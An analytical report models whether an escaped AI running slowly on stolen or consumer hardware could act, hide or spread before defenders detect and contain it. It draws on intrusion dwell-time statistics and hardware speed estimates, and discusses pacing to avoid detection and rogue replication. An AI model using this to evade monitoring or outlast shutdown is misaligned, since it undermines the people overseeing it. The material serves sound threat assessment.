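# Could a rogue AI running far below normal speed avoid detection? What intrusion dwell times show

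## The question, and the terms it uses

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of the people responsible for it. Writers usually picture one running in a data centre, reading and writing far faster than any person, and finishing before anyone has opened the first alert. A system cut off from its developer's data centre would have to run on stolen, rented or improvised machines, where it might think tens or hundreds of times more slowly. Whether it could still achieve anything before people found it and shut it down depends on two durations: how long its work takes, and how long defenders take to notice. There is data on at least the second, because security firms have for years measured how long human intruders stay hidden in computer networks.

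### A model at a hundredth of its speed

Suppose a copy of a capable AI model leaves the company that built it. The copy consists of the model's weights, the file of numbers the model learned in training. The copy ends up running unsupervised on a few ageing machines, at a hundredth of its usual speed, and begins to break into the network of an unrelated business. The business's defenders might notice the intrusion within days, or it might take them months.

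*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, judges it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on a cluster of computers that no authority monitors, because frontier models are relatively small. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) cautions that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. Both can be right if such a model would run on the hardware available to it, but poorly.

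Speed here means the rate at which a model produces tokens. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes. It is about three quarters of an English word, so a 500-word page is roughly 670 tokens. Native speed is the rate a model reaches on the data-centre hardware it was built for. The worked examples assume a native speed of 100 tokens per second, so a model writes the page in about seven seconds. The slowdown factor, written s, is native speed divided by actual speed. A model producing one token per second instead of 100 has s = 100 and takes eleven minutes to write the same page. Reasoning that takes an hour at native speed would take this model a little over four days.

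The meaning of "rogue" also varies. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) uses "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. A report about detection time can leave goals out of the definition, because defenders have just as long to notice a system that has misread its instructions as one with a hidden plan. Platformer covered a case in July 2026 in which agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's internal security tests. Those agents count as rogue whatever their goals were. An AI tool that a criminal directs does not, though its timings can still be informative.

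### Why slowness might matter, and why it might not

One side of the argument holds that an AI that thinks slowly has lost what made it dangerous. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) puts speed near the centre of the threat. AI agents automate operations "at machine speed and global scale", while defenders have long assumed that they will have time to repair a flaw after it becomes known. In *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026) describe a ransom attack they investigated for Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. A human attacker deployed AI agents on a company's network, and in less than ten hours they did what would normally take human operators around two weeks. The attack used no previously unknown software flaw and no exceptional skill, but its efficiency stood out to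 the investigators.

A slowdown would eat into that lead, but by how much depends on what filled the ten hours. Part of any such operation is thinking time, the time spent producing tokens, measured at native speed. The rest is fixed time, which does not depend on how fast the model thinks: scripts run, data moves across a network, somebody has to log in on Monday morning. Only thinking time stretches. The days a task takes from start to finish, its calendar time T, are therefore

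T = fixed time + s × thinking time.

This example uses ten hours as a round figure and sets s at 100. If the agents spent one hour thinking and nine waiting on machines, the slowed operation would take 109 hours, or about four and a half days, which is still well under the human team's two weeks. With an even split it would take three weeks, and if all ten hours were thinking, it would take six. The slowed AI would take as long as the human team if thinking filled about a third of the original ten hours. These splits are illustrative, and they favor the slow AI because they ignore the signs Cruz and colleagues saw of several models working in parallel, which a few poor machines could hardly sustain.

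Defenders may also run their own AI systems at full speed on proper hardware. A rogue AI at s = 100 would then be slower than the systems searching for it, as well as slower than it used to be.

The other side starts from human intruders, who often go unnoticed for months even though they work at human speed. *Modelling large-scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems with Advanced Persistent Threats*, an essay written for the ERA fellowship in 2023, models what an advanced AI might do on state-linked hacking groups, whose operations last months to years. In its main example, the SolarWinds espionage campaign, the attackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software and spent months inside the networks of US government departments before anyone found them. Such patience can be deliberate. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, the annual summary of break-ins investigated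 by Google's security consultancy Mandiant, reports that in 2025 criminal groups aimed for immediate impact, while espionage groups aimed for persistence and took care to stay hidden.

The comparison with human spies has two weak points, however. First, a state hacking operation may take a long time, but it involves a lot of thinking because it employs many people, usually tens to hundreds by the essay's account. A single model at s = 100 might take as long and think far less. Second, spies choose their pace. A human operator can respond within minutes when an administrator starts looking at a compromised server, whereas a model that needs eleven minutes to write a page of reasoning may still be working out what has changed when the administrator shuts the server down.

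To show how much the number of workers matters, the same essay takes the labour a major operation needs, 10,000 hours or more of skilled human work, and divides it by three quantities: the number of copies of the AI at work (N), the speed of each copy relative to a human (V), and the fraction of its actions that serve the hidden purpose instead of its assigned job (F). With 100 copies, each working five times as fast as a person and devoting one action in a hundred to the attack, the operation takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days. If the AI escapes its owners' oversight, it no longer has to do its assigned job, so F rises to 1 and the time drops to 20 hours.

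If every copy runs a hundred times slower, the operation again takes 2,000 hours, or 83 days, so the slowdown exactly cancels the speed gained by escaping. That is still within the 1 to 100 days the essay counts as feasible. But if the poor hardware supports only one copy instead of a hundred, the operation takes 200,000 hours, or nearly 23 years. This calculation is cruder than the formula for T above because it treats all the work as thinking, and the 10,000 hours are the essay's own rough estimate for the largest class of attack. Still, it shows that the effect of a hundredfold slowdown depends heavily on how big the task is and how many copies share it.

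### The defenders' clock

An intrusion begins with a foothold, the first machine or account inside a network that the intruder controls. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) mentions fake browser updates as a common way to get one. An employee installs the update, which gives the intruder control of the laptop. Breakout time is the time from the foothold until the intruder reaches a second machine or gains higher privileges. If the intruder takes control of the laptop at 9:00 and reaches a file server at 9:40, the breakout time is forty minutes. Defenders care about breakout time because, according to Mandiant, stopping an attack while it is confined to one system works much better than recovering after it spreads.

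Mandiant (2024) defines dwell time as the period an attacker is on a system "from compromise to detection". An intruder who breaks in on 1 March and is detected on 15 March has a dwell time of 14 days. Kutscher gives the same figure as the worldwide median for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025.

In larger organisations, the job of noticing intruders often belongs to a security operations centre, the team that reviews alerts and investigates suspected intrusions. Much of its work is triage, which means deciding which alerts are real and which to respond to first. An alert about the laptop may reach the team on 2 March and wait behind several hundred others until an analyst opens it on the 15th. In that case, the intruder was visible for almost the whole fortnight, but nobody detected it during that time.

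An intrusion ends with containment, when defenders have cut the intruder off from every system and credential it holds. This can happen after detection. Suppose the analyst disconnects the laptop on 15 March, but the intruder has also stolen an administrator's password and can still log in to the file server. The team works this out, cancels the password and isolates the server on 17 March. Containment comes two days after detection and 16 days after the foothold.

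### The test

The question about a slow AI now has a definite form. Does the calendar time of what it is trying to do come in under the time until defenders notice it and cut it off? In symbols, the AI completes its task if

T < dwell time + time from detection to containment,

and it completes the task unnoticed if T is shorter than the dwell time alone. In the March example, a ten-day task finishes with four days to spare before anyone knows. A 15-day task finishes too, in the gap between the analyst's discovery and the cancelled password. A three-week task fails.

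Defenders already make this comparison for human attackers. Mandiant (2022) welcomed a fall in the typical dwell time but warned that a determined attacker needs only a few days to reach its objective. Two years later, Mandiant compared the latest median dwell time with the time its own red teams need, which averages five to seven days. Red teams are specialists whom companies hire to attack them as an exercise. A slow AI would take longer to do the same work, and its dwell time may also differ if slow activity is harder or easier to spot.

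Dwell times vary enormously between intrusions, so the test gives a probability rather than a yes or no. Dwell time begins when the intruder gains a foothold, so earlier work does not count toward it. The ERA essay estimates that preparation, such as studying the target and assembling tools, makes up most of a major operation. A slow AI could in principle do much of its thinking before it touches the target.

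That helps only if the AI has somewhere it can run safely. On hijacked machines, the owner could notice it from the day it arrives. The developer of the model may also be searching for it. A rogue AI can therefore face several deadlines at once, and the earliest determines how much time it has.

### Acting, hiding and expanding

How much time a rogue AI needs depends on what it has to accomplish. The least demanding goal is to complete one act, such as copying a particular set of files or sending a payment. Detecting the AI after the act is complete does not undo it, so for this case it is enough to compare T once with the time defenders take to detect the AI.

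A rogue AI has to stay hidden indefinitely, and each day brings another chance of discovery. Its prospects depend on how small that daily chance is and whether running slowly reduces it. Slowness might help. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI from public information, suggests that a more capable agent may learn to pace its activity to avoid detection. A slowed model's activity is spread out whether or not anyone intended it, with fewer logins and fewer mistakes per day. But the machines it runs on may be at full load around the clock even if they produce few tokens, and their owner can notice that.

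Expansion means gaining machines and copies faster than defenders remove them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the end point "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown until they form a self-sustaining population that outlives its original task. A slow AI might complete a single act many times over and still fail to expand, because it shrinks if it adds one machine a month while defenders find and clean two.

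These goals can conflict. *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, a short story from 2022, has an escaped AI running "agonizingly slowly, as if running on a laptop" on its first stolen server. Lying low for years gives it the best odds if nobody has noticed the escape, but if somebody has, a single shutdown would end it, because only one copy exists. It cannot tell which is true, and it chooses to spread fast. In the story, it then gets all the computing power it needs to do so. An AI stuck at s = 100 would face the same uncertainty but would be largely unable to spread fast.

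### What has to be estimated

Putting numbers on the test takes the following inputs, in this order:

1. The dwell times of past intruders, taken as a whole spread of values, since a median hides both the intruders whom defenders catch in hours and those who last for years.
2. The slowdown factor s on hardware that a rogue AI could plausibly obtain.
3. The thinking time and fixed time in an intrusion, which together with s give T.
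4. The daily detection chance, meaning the probability that defenders notice in the next day an intruder they have not noticed yet. At 5 percent, they would find about five of every hundred hidden intruders between one morning and the next. Automated tools and human analysts react to different things, so slowness may affect the two differently.
5. The time defenders need to get from detection to containment.
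6. For expansion only, the rate at which the AI gains machines and the rate at which defenders take them back.

The first five give the odds that a slow AI finishes a task at all and the odds that it does so unnoticed. The sixth is relevant to whether it could spread. Recorded incidents involving AI agents then provide a check on the result, since investigators know how long the activity lasted and who noticed it.

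## How long intruders go unnoticed, and how to read the figures

Mandiant's median of 14 days comes from more than 500,000 hours of investigations into targeted attacks in 2025. The median was 146 days in 2015, 10 in 2023 and 11 in 2024, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026: Initial Access Handoff Shrinks From Hours to 22 Seconds* (2026). The typical intruder now goes unnoticed for about a tenth as long as a decade ago, although the median has risen slightly over the last two years. At s = 100, an AI could do about three and a half hours of native-speed thinking in 14 days, compared with 35 hours in 146 days.

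### The spread behind the median

Mandiant attributes the latest rise largely to espionage groups and to North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. The median dwell time was 122 days in both categories. Several of the IT workers stayed undetected for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives intruders a hidden way back into a network, lasted even longer, 393 days on average. That figure is a mean, which a few very long cases can raise, so it is not directly comparable with the medians. Intruders install BRICKSTORM on network appliances, such as the gateways through which employees connect from home. These appliances cannot run endpoint detection software, which watches ordinary computers for suspicious behaviour. Palo Alto Networks'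 *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) describes a separate year-long campaign, followed by Unit 42, that used the same malware against IT service providers and similar companies.

The rise from 11 to 14 days may reflect a change in the mix of attackers rather than worse defense. Espionage groups made up 16 percent of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed in 2025, twice their share in 2024, while the share of financially motivated groups fell from 55 to 41 percent. Slightly fewer intrusions came to light within a week, and more lasted between a week and six months. A larger share of espionage cases would produce that pattern even if defenders caught each kind of intruder as fast as before.

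The figures also differ by who noticed the intruder. Help Net Security reports a median of about nine days where the organisation found the intruder itself and 25 where an outsider reported it. For 2024, Mandiant gave 10 and 26 days. (Help Net Security's 2024 figure for outside reports, 11 days, looks like that year's overall median.) Both medians fell by a day, and organisations found a larger share of the intruders themselves, yet the overall median rose by three days. This is possible because medians do not combine the way totals do. The rise must come from the cases in which attackers announced themselves, or from how the other cases were spread around their medians.

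Neither nine nor 25 days is a good estimate of a future intruder's dwell time. Both figures come from cases grouped by who eventually noticed the break-in, which nobody knows on the day it happens.

### Other datasets, other clocks

The British security company Sophos measures nearly the same thing as Mandiant. *It Takes Less Than a Day for Attackers to Reach Active Directory* (2023) defines dwell time as the time from the start of an attack to its detection. The median in the company's latest data, published in *Nowhere, man* (2026), is only three days. The data cover 661 cases from November 2024 to October 2025, 84 percent of them from organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. In 69 percent of the cases, Sophos was already monitoring the customer's network when the intruder arrived, and the median for those cases was two days. Organisations that called Sophos in to investigate had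 a median of five days, or six excluding ransomware cases.

The mix of customers alone can change the median dwell time. Sophos's median fell from four days to two in 2024, primarily because the company had added its monitored customers to the data, according to Channel Insider's *Sophos Releases 2025 Active Adversary Report, ID’s Top Risks* (2025).

Palo Alto Networks instead measures the time from the first compromise to the theft of data. The median across its cases was two days. The fastest quarter took 72 minutes or less, compared with 285 minutes the year before. These figures show how quickly human attackers steal data, but not when anyone noticed them. People who quote them next to Mandiant's 14 days as evidence of falling dwell times are confusing two measurements.

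In Sophos's own cases, attackers typically took data about 79 hours after the attack began, and detection followed less than two hours later. The theft may have set off an alarm, or a ransom note may have arrived soon afterwards. Either way, the dwell time in those cases depended heavily on the attacker's schedule. With the same defenders and the same alarms, an intruder that needed three weeks to take the data might have had a dwell time of three weeks. This is a reason to expect a slow AI to go undetected for more days than a fast intruder that produces the same amount of detectable activity.

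The longest times come from an annual survey of data breaches by IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) gives the latest sample as 602 organisations, whose breaches fell between March 2025 and February 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) gives the averages as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, or 247 in total.

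The 14-day and 183-day figures differ partly because the first is a median and the second is a mean. If nine intruders go unnoticed for ten days each and the tenth for 1,000 days, the median is ten days and the mean is 109. The populations also differ, since IBM surveys organisations about data breaches, while Mandiant uses its own investigations of targeted attacks.

IBM's 64 days also give a first figure for the time between detection and containment, which the test for a slow AI adds to the dwell time. An intruder can keep attacking during this period. In one case that Sophos handled, an attacker stole employees' logins with fake emails, and the company was slow to reset them. Nearly a week later, the attacker still had a working session and sent another wave of emails from inside the company. But the 64 days are also a mean, and organisations may do much of their containing in the first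 hours, so an intruder cannot count on two more months of useful access after detection.

### What the figures leave out

*Stay Ahead of Ransomware* (Chapman, 2026), a review of that year's reports for the training organisation SANS, cautions that each firm draws its data from its own clients, so its trends may not match what any other organisation experiences. Dwell-time datasets also omit intrusions that nobody found, because these have no end date.

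Leaving out intruders who are never found lowers the median modestly, but greatly lowers any estimate of how many survive for months. Suppose that 100 intruders break in. Defenders eventually find 80 of them, with a median of 14 days and the same chance of discovery every day, and never find the other 20. The published median is 14 days, but defenders take about 20 days to find half of all 100. Only about one in 400 of the intruders who are eventually found lasts 122 days, compared with one in five of all intruders. The 20 percent is invented for this example, and nobody knows the real share.

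Some undiscovered intruders have already left. Sophos describes thieves who enter a network quietly, take data and leave without identifying themselves or making contact. Others are still inside and will be counted in a later year's figures. If intrusions are becoming more common, this delay makes each year's dwell times look shorter than they really are, because the newest intrusions are counted only if defenders caught them quickly.

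Even for a known intrusion, investigators may not be able to tell when it began. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, and Kutscher points out that with dwell times of nearly 400 days, they cannot see how the intruder first got in. Firewall logs are often kept for even less time. Sophos found some firewalls that kept logs for seven days by default, and others for only 24 hours. If an intruder appears on every day of a 90-day log, the investigator knows only that the dwell time was at least 90 days. Sophos also excludes cases it cannot clarify, and those may well be long intrusions more often than short ones.

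Stolen passwords make it even harder to date the start of an intrusion. In 42 percent of Sophos' cases, the root cause was a compromised login about which investigators could learn nothing more. The company notes that a thief may have taken such a login long before anyone used it. Dwell time measured from the first use leaves out that earlier period.

The Palo Alto Networks data covers only intrusions serious enough for the organisation's own security team to call for help, which biases the dwell times in both directions. It leaves out intrusions that ordinary security software stopped within minutes, and this pushes the recorded times up. It also leaves out families and small businesses with no IT staff, because they don't hire incident-response firms. Intruders on their computers could last for years without being counted, which pushes the recorded times down. This second omission matters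 more for a rogue AI, because it would have the best chance of staying on poorly watched machines.

Some intrusions come to light because the attackers reveal them. Ransomware crews lock an organisation's files and demand money, so they eventually have to contact the victim. In 44 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attackers, compared with 14 percent of all cases. Help Net Security reports that ransomware made up 13 percent of the investigations, so other criminals must also announce themselves, presumably those who threaten to publish stolen data.

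Mandiant reports that in 2024 the median dwell time was five days for intrusions that the attackers themselves revealed. This figure is a poor measure of how well defenders detect intruders, because nobody learns how much longer those attackers could have stayed hidden. Growth in such attacks may explain part of the long fall in dwell times since 2015, although better detection surely explains some of it too. A slow AI with no reason to announce itself would be easier to catch only to the extent that the fall reflects better detection.

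### From a median to a daily chance

To compare a dwell time with the calendar time of a task, it helps to turn the median into a daily detection chance. Call the chance p and assume for the moment that it is the same every day. An intruder survives one day unnoticed with probability 1 − p, two days with probability (1 − p)², and t days with probability (1 − p)ᵗ. The median m is the day by which half of the intruders have gone, so

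(1 − p)ᵐ = 1/2, which gives p = 1 − 2^(−1/m).

The table shows p for several of the medians above. The two shortest medians come from Sophos and the others from Mandiant. p falls from 4.8 percent for a median of 14 days to 0.57 percent for a median of 122 days, less than an eighth as much.

| Cases | Median dwell time | Implied daily chance |
|---|---|---|
| Networks already under monitoring, 2025 | 2 days | 29% |
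| Organisations that called in investigators, no ransomware, 2025 | 6 days | 11% |
| All targeted attacks investigated, 2025 | 14 days | 4.8% |
| Espionage groups, and North Korean IT workers, 2025 | 122 days | 0.57% |
| All targeted attacks investigated, 2015 | 146 days | 0.47% |

If an intruder has the same chance p of being detected each day, the average dwell time is 1/p days. BRICKSTORM's average of 393 days therefore corresponds to a daily detection chance of about 0.25 percent.

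Converting a median dwell time into a daily chance of detection gives a misleading result unless the calculation allows for attackers who announce themselves. If defenders notice four of ten ransomware crews on day three and the other six announce themselves on day five, the recorded median is five days, which the formula converts to a daily chance of 13 percent. But the defenders had 42 intruder-days (four crews for three days and six crews for five) and noticed four crews, which is 9.5 percent a day. At that rate they would have needed about seven days to find half of the crews. The correct method counts each crew as unnoticed until it announces itself, then drops it from the calculation. Deleting those crews entirely would greatly overstate the daily chance of detection, because only the four that the defenders caught would remain.

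### Why the chance falls over time

The assumption of a constant chance of detection fails for Mandiant's cases. Cybernexum's *M-Trends 2025* (2025), a summary of the previous year's edition, reports that 45.1 percent of intrusions were detected within a week, as were 56.5 percent of those involving ransomware. The median dwell time that year was 11 days, and a constant chance of detection with that median would have exposed only 36 percent of intruders in the first week.

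About 55 percent of the intruders were still hidden after seven days and 50 percent after 11. An intruder's average daily chance of exposure therefore fell from about 8 percent in the first week to a little over 2 percent over the next four days. Some of the early exposures were attackers announcing themselves, which exaggerates the drop. The exact values are also somewhat uncertain, because the figure of 45.1 percent exposed in the first week comes from a secondary summary, but the drop is too big for rounding to explain.

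This can happen without any individual intruder getting better at hiding. Suppose that 75 of 100 intruders are easy to find, with a 7 percent chance of being found each day, and the other 25 are hard to find, with a daily chance of 0.57 percent, which matches a median of 122 days. I chose these proportions to give the whole group a median of 14 days. The table compares this group with 100 identical intruders who have the same median.

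| Day | Still unnoticed, all identical (4.8% a day) | Still unnoticed, mixed group | Hard cases among the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 71 | 69 | 24 |
| 14 | 50 | 50 | 23 |
| 30 | 23 | 30 | 21 |
| 90 | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 180 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

For the first two weeks the groups are almost indistinguishable. By day 90 the mixed group has about 13 times as many survivors (15.1 against 1.16 before rounding), nearly all of them hard cases. The average daily chance of detection in that group falls from 5.4 percent at the start to 2.4 percent by day 30 and 0.6 percent by day 90. Each intruder's own chance stays the same, but the average falls because the easy ones are caught sooner. The mean dwell time is about 55 days for the mixed group and 21 for the identical intruders, so the two would look quite different in a survey that reported averages.

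If the chance of detection were 4.8 percent every day, an intruder would have about one chance in 85 of finishing a three-month task unnoticed. In the mixed group, the chance is about one in seven. Neither figure is right for any particular intruder, because one that is easy to detect has roughly one chance in 700 and one that is hard to detect has three in five. Most of the uncertainty about whether a long task will go unnoticed therefore comes from not knowing which kind of intruder is attempting it.

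### Which intruders a slow AI resembles

Like a spy, a rogue AI that wanted to persist would have no reason to announce itself and every reason to keep its access for a long time. Help Net Security associates longer intrusions with habits such as relying on tools already in a network and behaving like an ordinary administrator. These habits require judgement more than speed, and a capable model could have that judgement even if it took eleven minutes to write a page.

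Spies last 122 days because they are skilled, have colleagues and hide where nobody is looking, not because they are slow. An intruder that only copies their pace gains none of these advantages. Some of the hiding places would also be of limited use to an AI. Kutscher notes that the appliances on which BRICKSTORM hides have minimal storage, so a large model could not run there. It could keep a foothold on such a device and run elsewhere, but then somebody might notice the machines it runs on.

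Ordinary criminals are probably a better comparison for an AI of middling skill. Many of them use well-known tools and make mistakes that monitoring software recognises. The closest match is criminals who keep quiet, so the most relevant figure is the median dwell time of six days in Sophos' cases without ransomware. The match is imperfect because those cases can include ransomware crews whom defenders stopped before they locked any files. Criminals also work quickly. If detection tends to follow a conspicuous step such as data theft, an AI that takes ten times as long to reach that step may go unnoticed for well over six days.

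The North Korean IT workers are comparable to a rogue AI that already has legitimate access, such as a company's own agent that began to act outside its instructions. The workers have valid accounts and real duties, so defenders have no break-in to find, and much of their activity looks normal because it is part of the job. An escaped copy would first have to get hired. Palo Alto Networks reports that North Korean workers increasingly use deepfakes to pass remote hiring checks, but a model running at one token per second produces only about 45 words a minute, too few for a normal conversation. Written work would be easier, because the same model could produce about 65,000 words a day, minus any it uses for reasoning.

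How the AI got its access, and whether it has to do anything conspicuous, therefore matter more than its speed when choosing which median to use. For an escaped model that runs on hijacked machines and hasn't been shown to hide well, medians of six to 14 days are a reasonable starting point, which means a daily chance of detection of roughly 5 to 11 percent. The 122-day median suits an AI that has legitimate access or has shown that it can hide as well as a professional spy. When nobody knows which description applies, the mixed group can represent that uncertainty, with the share of hard cases standing for the probability that the AI is one of them. The AI has about a 15 percent chance of remaining unnoticed for 90 days if that share is 25 percent, and about a 6 percent chance if it is 10 percent.

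## How slowly an AI would run on hardware it could obtain

An AI that went unnoticed for 90 days could do 45 days' worth of native-speed thinking at s = 2, but less than one day's worth at s = 100. Which slowdown is realistic depends mainly on the memory of the machines it runs on.

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the computer has to read the model's weights, billions of numbers called parameters, from memory again. The processor does very little arithmetic with each parameter. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) estimates that an ordinary processor would need to do at least 20 operations on every byte it loads before arithmetic, rather than memory, limited its speed. Writing a token takes about four operations per byte, so the processor mostly waits for data.

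The rate at which data moves from memory to the processor is called memory bandwidth. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the resulting limit for a single stream of text:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token.

Reading fewer bytes raises this limit, but faster arithmetic does not. One way to read fewer bytes is to store each parameter less precisely, for instance in 4 bits (half a byte) instead of the usual 16. Another is to build the model as a mixture of experts, which divides most of the model into many small networks and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-R1, a large model whose weights anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active, meaning used for a given token.

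### Three kinds of hardware

A model with 40 billion active parameters at 4 bits each reads 20 GB per token, so it needs at least 2,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth to reach the native speed of 100 tokens per second. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 3,350 GB/s. A good gaming graphics card has about 1,000 GB/s, and the main memory of an ordinary computer has perhaps 80 GB/s.

An AI could also spread the model over several machines. Each machine holds some of the model's layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the result to the next. A token has to pass through every machine before work on the next token can start. With twenty machines in a ring and 50 milliseconds per hop, network delay alone adds one second per token. A 50-millisecond hop is plausible for machines scattered across a continent, since *DeServe* (2025) puts the time for a packet to cross the United States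 at about 60 milliseconds.

| Hardware | Time per token | Tokens per second | s | Time for one hour of native-speed thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics card that can hold the weights, 1,000 GB/s | 0.02 s | 50 | 2 | 2 hours |
| Ordinary computer's memory, 80 GB/s | 0.25 s | 4 | 25 | 25 hours |
| Twenty machines, 50 ms per hop | about 1 s | about 1 | about 100 | about 4 days |

### How the estimates compare with measurements

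No consumer graphics card can hold all of DeepSeek-R1, so the closest test of the first case used a server with similar memory bandwidth. In *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran the model on a machine with two low-end server processors, two gaming cards and 1,228 GB/s of main-memory bandwidth. The model generated 28 tokens per second at 4 bits and 21.5 at 8 bits. Kimi-K2, which has a trillion parameters, reached 22.4. These speeds correspond to s of about 4 or 5. The formula gives a limit of roughly 55 tokens per second for the 4-bit version, about twice the measured speed.

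Data-centre chips can fall even further short of their limit. In *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, Chen (2026) measured small models on several Nvidia chips. The modest L4 reached 81 percent of the speed its memory bandwidth allows, and the H100 only 27 percent. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth but generated text only about four times as fast, largely because launching each small operation takes some time regardless of memory speed. Better software recovered part of the loss. Comparing bandwidths alone can therefore exaggerate how much slower weak hardware is.

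For an ordinary computer, 4 tokens per second is probably optimistic. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* gives a typical memory bandwidth of about 50 GB/s, which would allow 2.5 tokens per second. Wang and colleagues expect speed on weaker machines to fall roughly in proportion to memory bandwidth. Scaling their 28 tokens per second down to a machine with 80 GB/s gives 1.8 tokens per second, or an s of about 55.

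Long tasks slow a model down further. The computer stores intermediate results for all the text the model is working with and reads them again for every new token. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Patel and Singh calculate that these results take up 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens of text and 43 GB for 128,000, which is more than the model's weights take up at 4 bits each. On the server that ran DeepSeek-R1, speed fell from 28 to 19 tokens per second when the text reached 128,000 tokens. An AI that worked for weeks would have to discard or summarise much of what it had read, or accept a larger slowdown.

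Published results roughly support the estimate for networked machines. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (Berenbaum and Venkatachalam, 2026) cites an earlier system, Petals, that ran a 176-billion-parameter model on volunteers' graphics cards over the internet at about one step per second. Berenbaum and Venkatachalam split a 70-billion-parameter model across four PCs connected through a relay and got 1.74 tokens per second.

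They then added a small draft model that predicts the next ten tokens, so the large model can check all ten in one pass through the machines. This raised the speed to 5.42 tokens per second (s = 18) without changing the output. A similar gain would reduce s in the twenty-machine case from 100 to about 30.

The layout of the network also affects speed. In another of their tests, three machines running a smaller model generated 12.5 tokens per second on a local network and 3.3 with a 50-millisecond delay in each direction. The delay added about 225 milliseconds per token, or a little over four network crossings, because results also had to travel back to the first machine. If twenty machines in a line sent each result back the way it came, every token would need 38 crossings, and s would be about 190.

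### Memory is the first obstacle

These speeds assume that the weights fit in memory. This applies even to mixture-of-experts models, because they may use any of their experts for the next token. DeepSeek-R1 takes 404 GB at 4 bits, whereas a high-end gaming card such as the RTX 4090 has 24 GB.

Leading companies do not publish the size of their models. One commenter in an online forum discussion about escaped AIs guessed that the weights might take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter, which would mean about ten trillion parameters. Weights of that size would fill the memory of more than 200 RTX 4090s, or of five servers like the one that ran DeepSeek-R1.

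A model that needs more memory would also run more slowly. Spreading a 5-terabyte model over PCs with 32 GB each would take at least 157 of them. At 50 milliseconds per hop, each token would take almost eight seconds, so s would be nearly 800. Such a model would probably also read far more than 20 GB per token. If the same share of its parameters were active as in DeepSeek-R1, it would read about 275 GB, and s would exceed 1,100 on ordinary memory. The estimate of s = 100 therefore suits a model of a few hundred gigabytes better than one of several terabytes.

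The alternative to more machines is to keep some of the weights in slower storage. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *Silicon Showdown*, found that a model too big for its graphics card loses over 90 percent of its speed when the rest has to sit in the computer's main memory. This would turn s = 2 into s = 20 or more. If main memory is too small as well, the computer has to read from its disk. Leaving out arithmetic, which can also be the limit on weak chips, the formula in *LazyWeights* (2026) becomes

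time per token ≈ (bytes read from memory ÷ memory bandwidth) + (bytes read from disk ÷ disk bandwidth).

A disk that delivers 5 GB/s would take four seconds to supply 20 GB, which gives s = 400. In *DeepInfer-Mac*, Li (2026) ran a model with about 750 billion parameters on a laptop with 24 GB of memory, leaving most of the weights on disk. The model generated between 0.21 and 0.72 tokens per second, so s was between roughly 140 and 480.

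The laptop was also slow to read. It took more than five minutes to process a prompt of 3,764 tokens, or about six pages, before it wrote anything. That is about twelve tokens per second, still much faster than it wrote, because a model can process many tokens of existing text at once. The DeepSeek-R1 server could read 32,000 tokens in 30 seconds. Slow reading would hinder an AI that has to go through many files and logs as much as slow writing would.

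Better software and a smaller model can avoid much of the penalty. *Millie 2* (2026) reports 20 tokens per second, or s = 5, for a 177-billion-parameter model on a 24 GB laptop, using less than 7 GiB of memory. The software makes the model more likely to use experts already in memory, which slightly changes its predictions. In one test, this reduced the typical number of experts fetched from disk per layer from five to one.

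An AI could avoid these limits by buying access to a model in the cloud, but then a company would be running every step of its reasoning. *Signals in the Noise* argues that cloud providers are the most reliable place to look for a rogue AI because frontier reasoning has to pass through a few of them. The DeepSeek-R1 results show that one well-equipped server is enough to run that model, so the claim is not true of every large model. It is more plausible for a model of several terabytes.

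### One line of thought and total output

The slowdown factor applies to a single line of thought, in which each token depends on the tokens before it. A computer can work on several lines at once and read many of the weights once for all of them. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) calculates that a data-centre chip running a small model is limited to about 145 tokens per second for one session, but has enough arithmetic capacity for roughly 10,000 tokens per second across all sessions.

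Consumer cards show the same effect. Javat and Kazakov measured 151 tokens per second for a single request to an 8-billion-parameter model on an RTX 5090, a gaming card. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports a total of 4,678 tokens per second for the same model and card when many requests ran together, but no single request became faster. *Channel Selection for Mixture-of-Experts Decoding Needs No Calibration Data* (2026) reports that the time per token on one workstation card rose from 6.3 to 38.2 milliseconds as the number of simultaneous requests grew.

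The gain from running several requests at once is much smaller for a large mixture-of-experts model held in main memory, because different requests need different experts and the computer has to read more weights. Running six requests at once on the DeepSeek-R1 server produced text only 1.6 times as fast as running one. The speed of each request fell from 21.5 to about six tokens per second.

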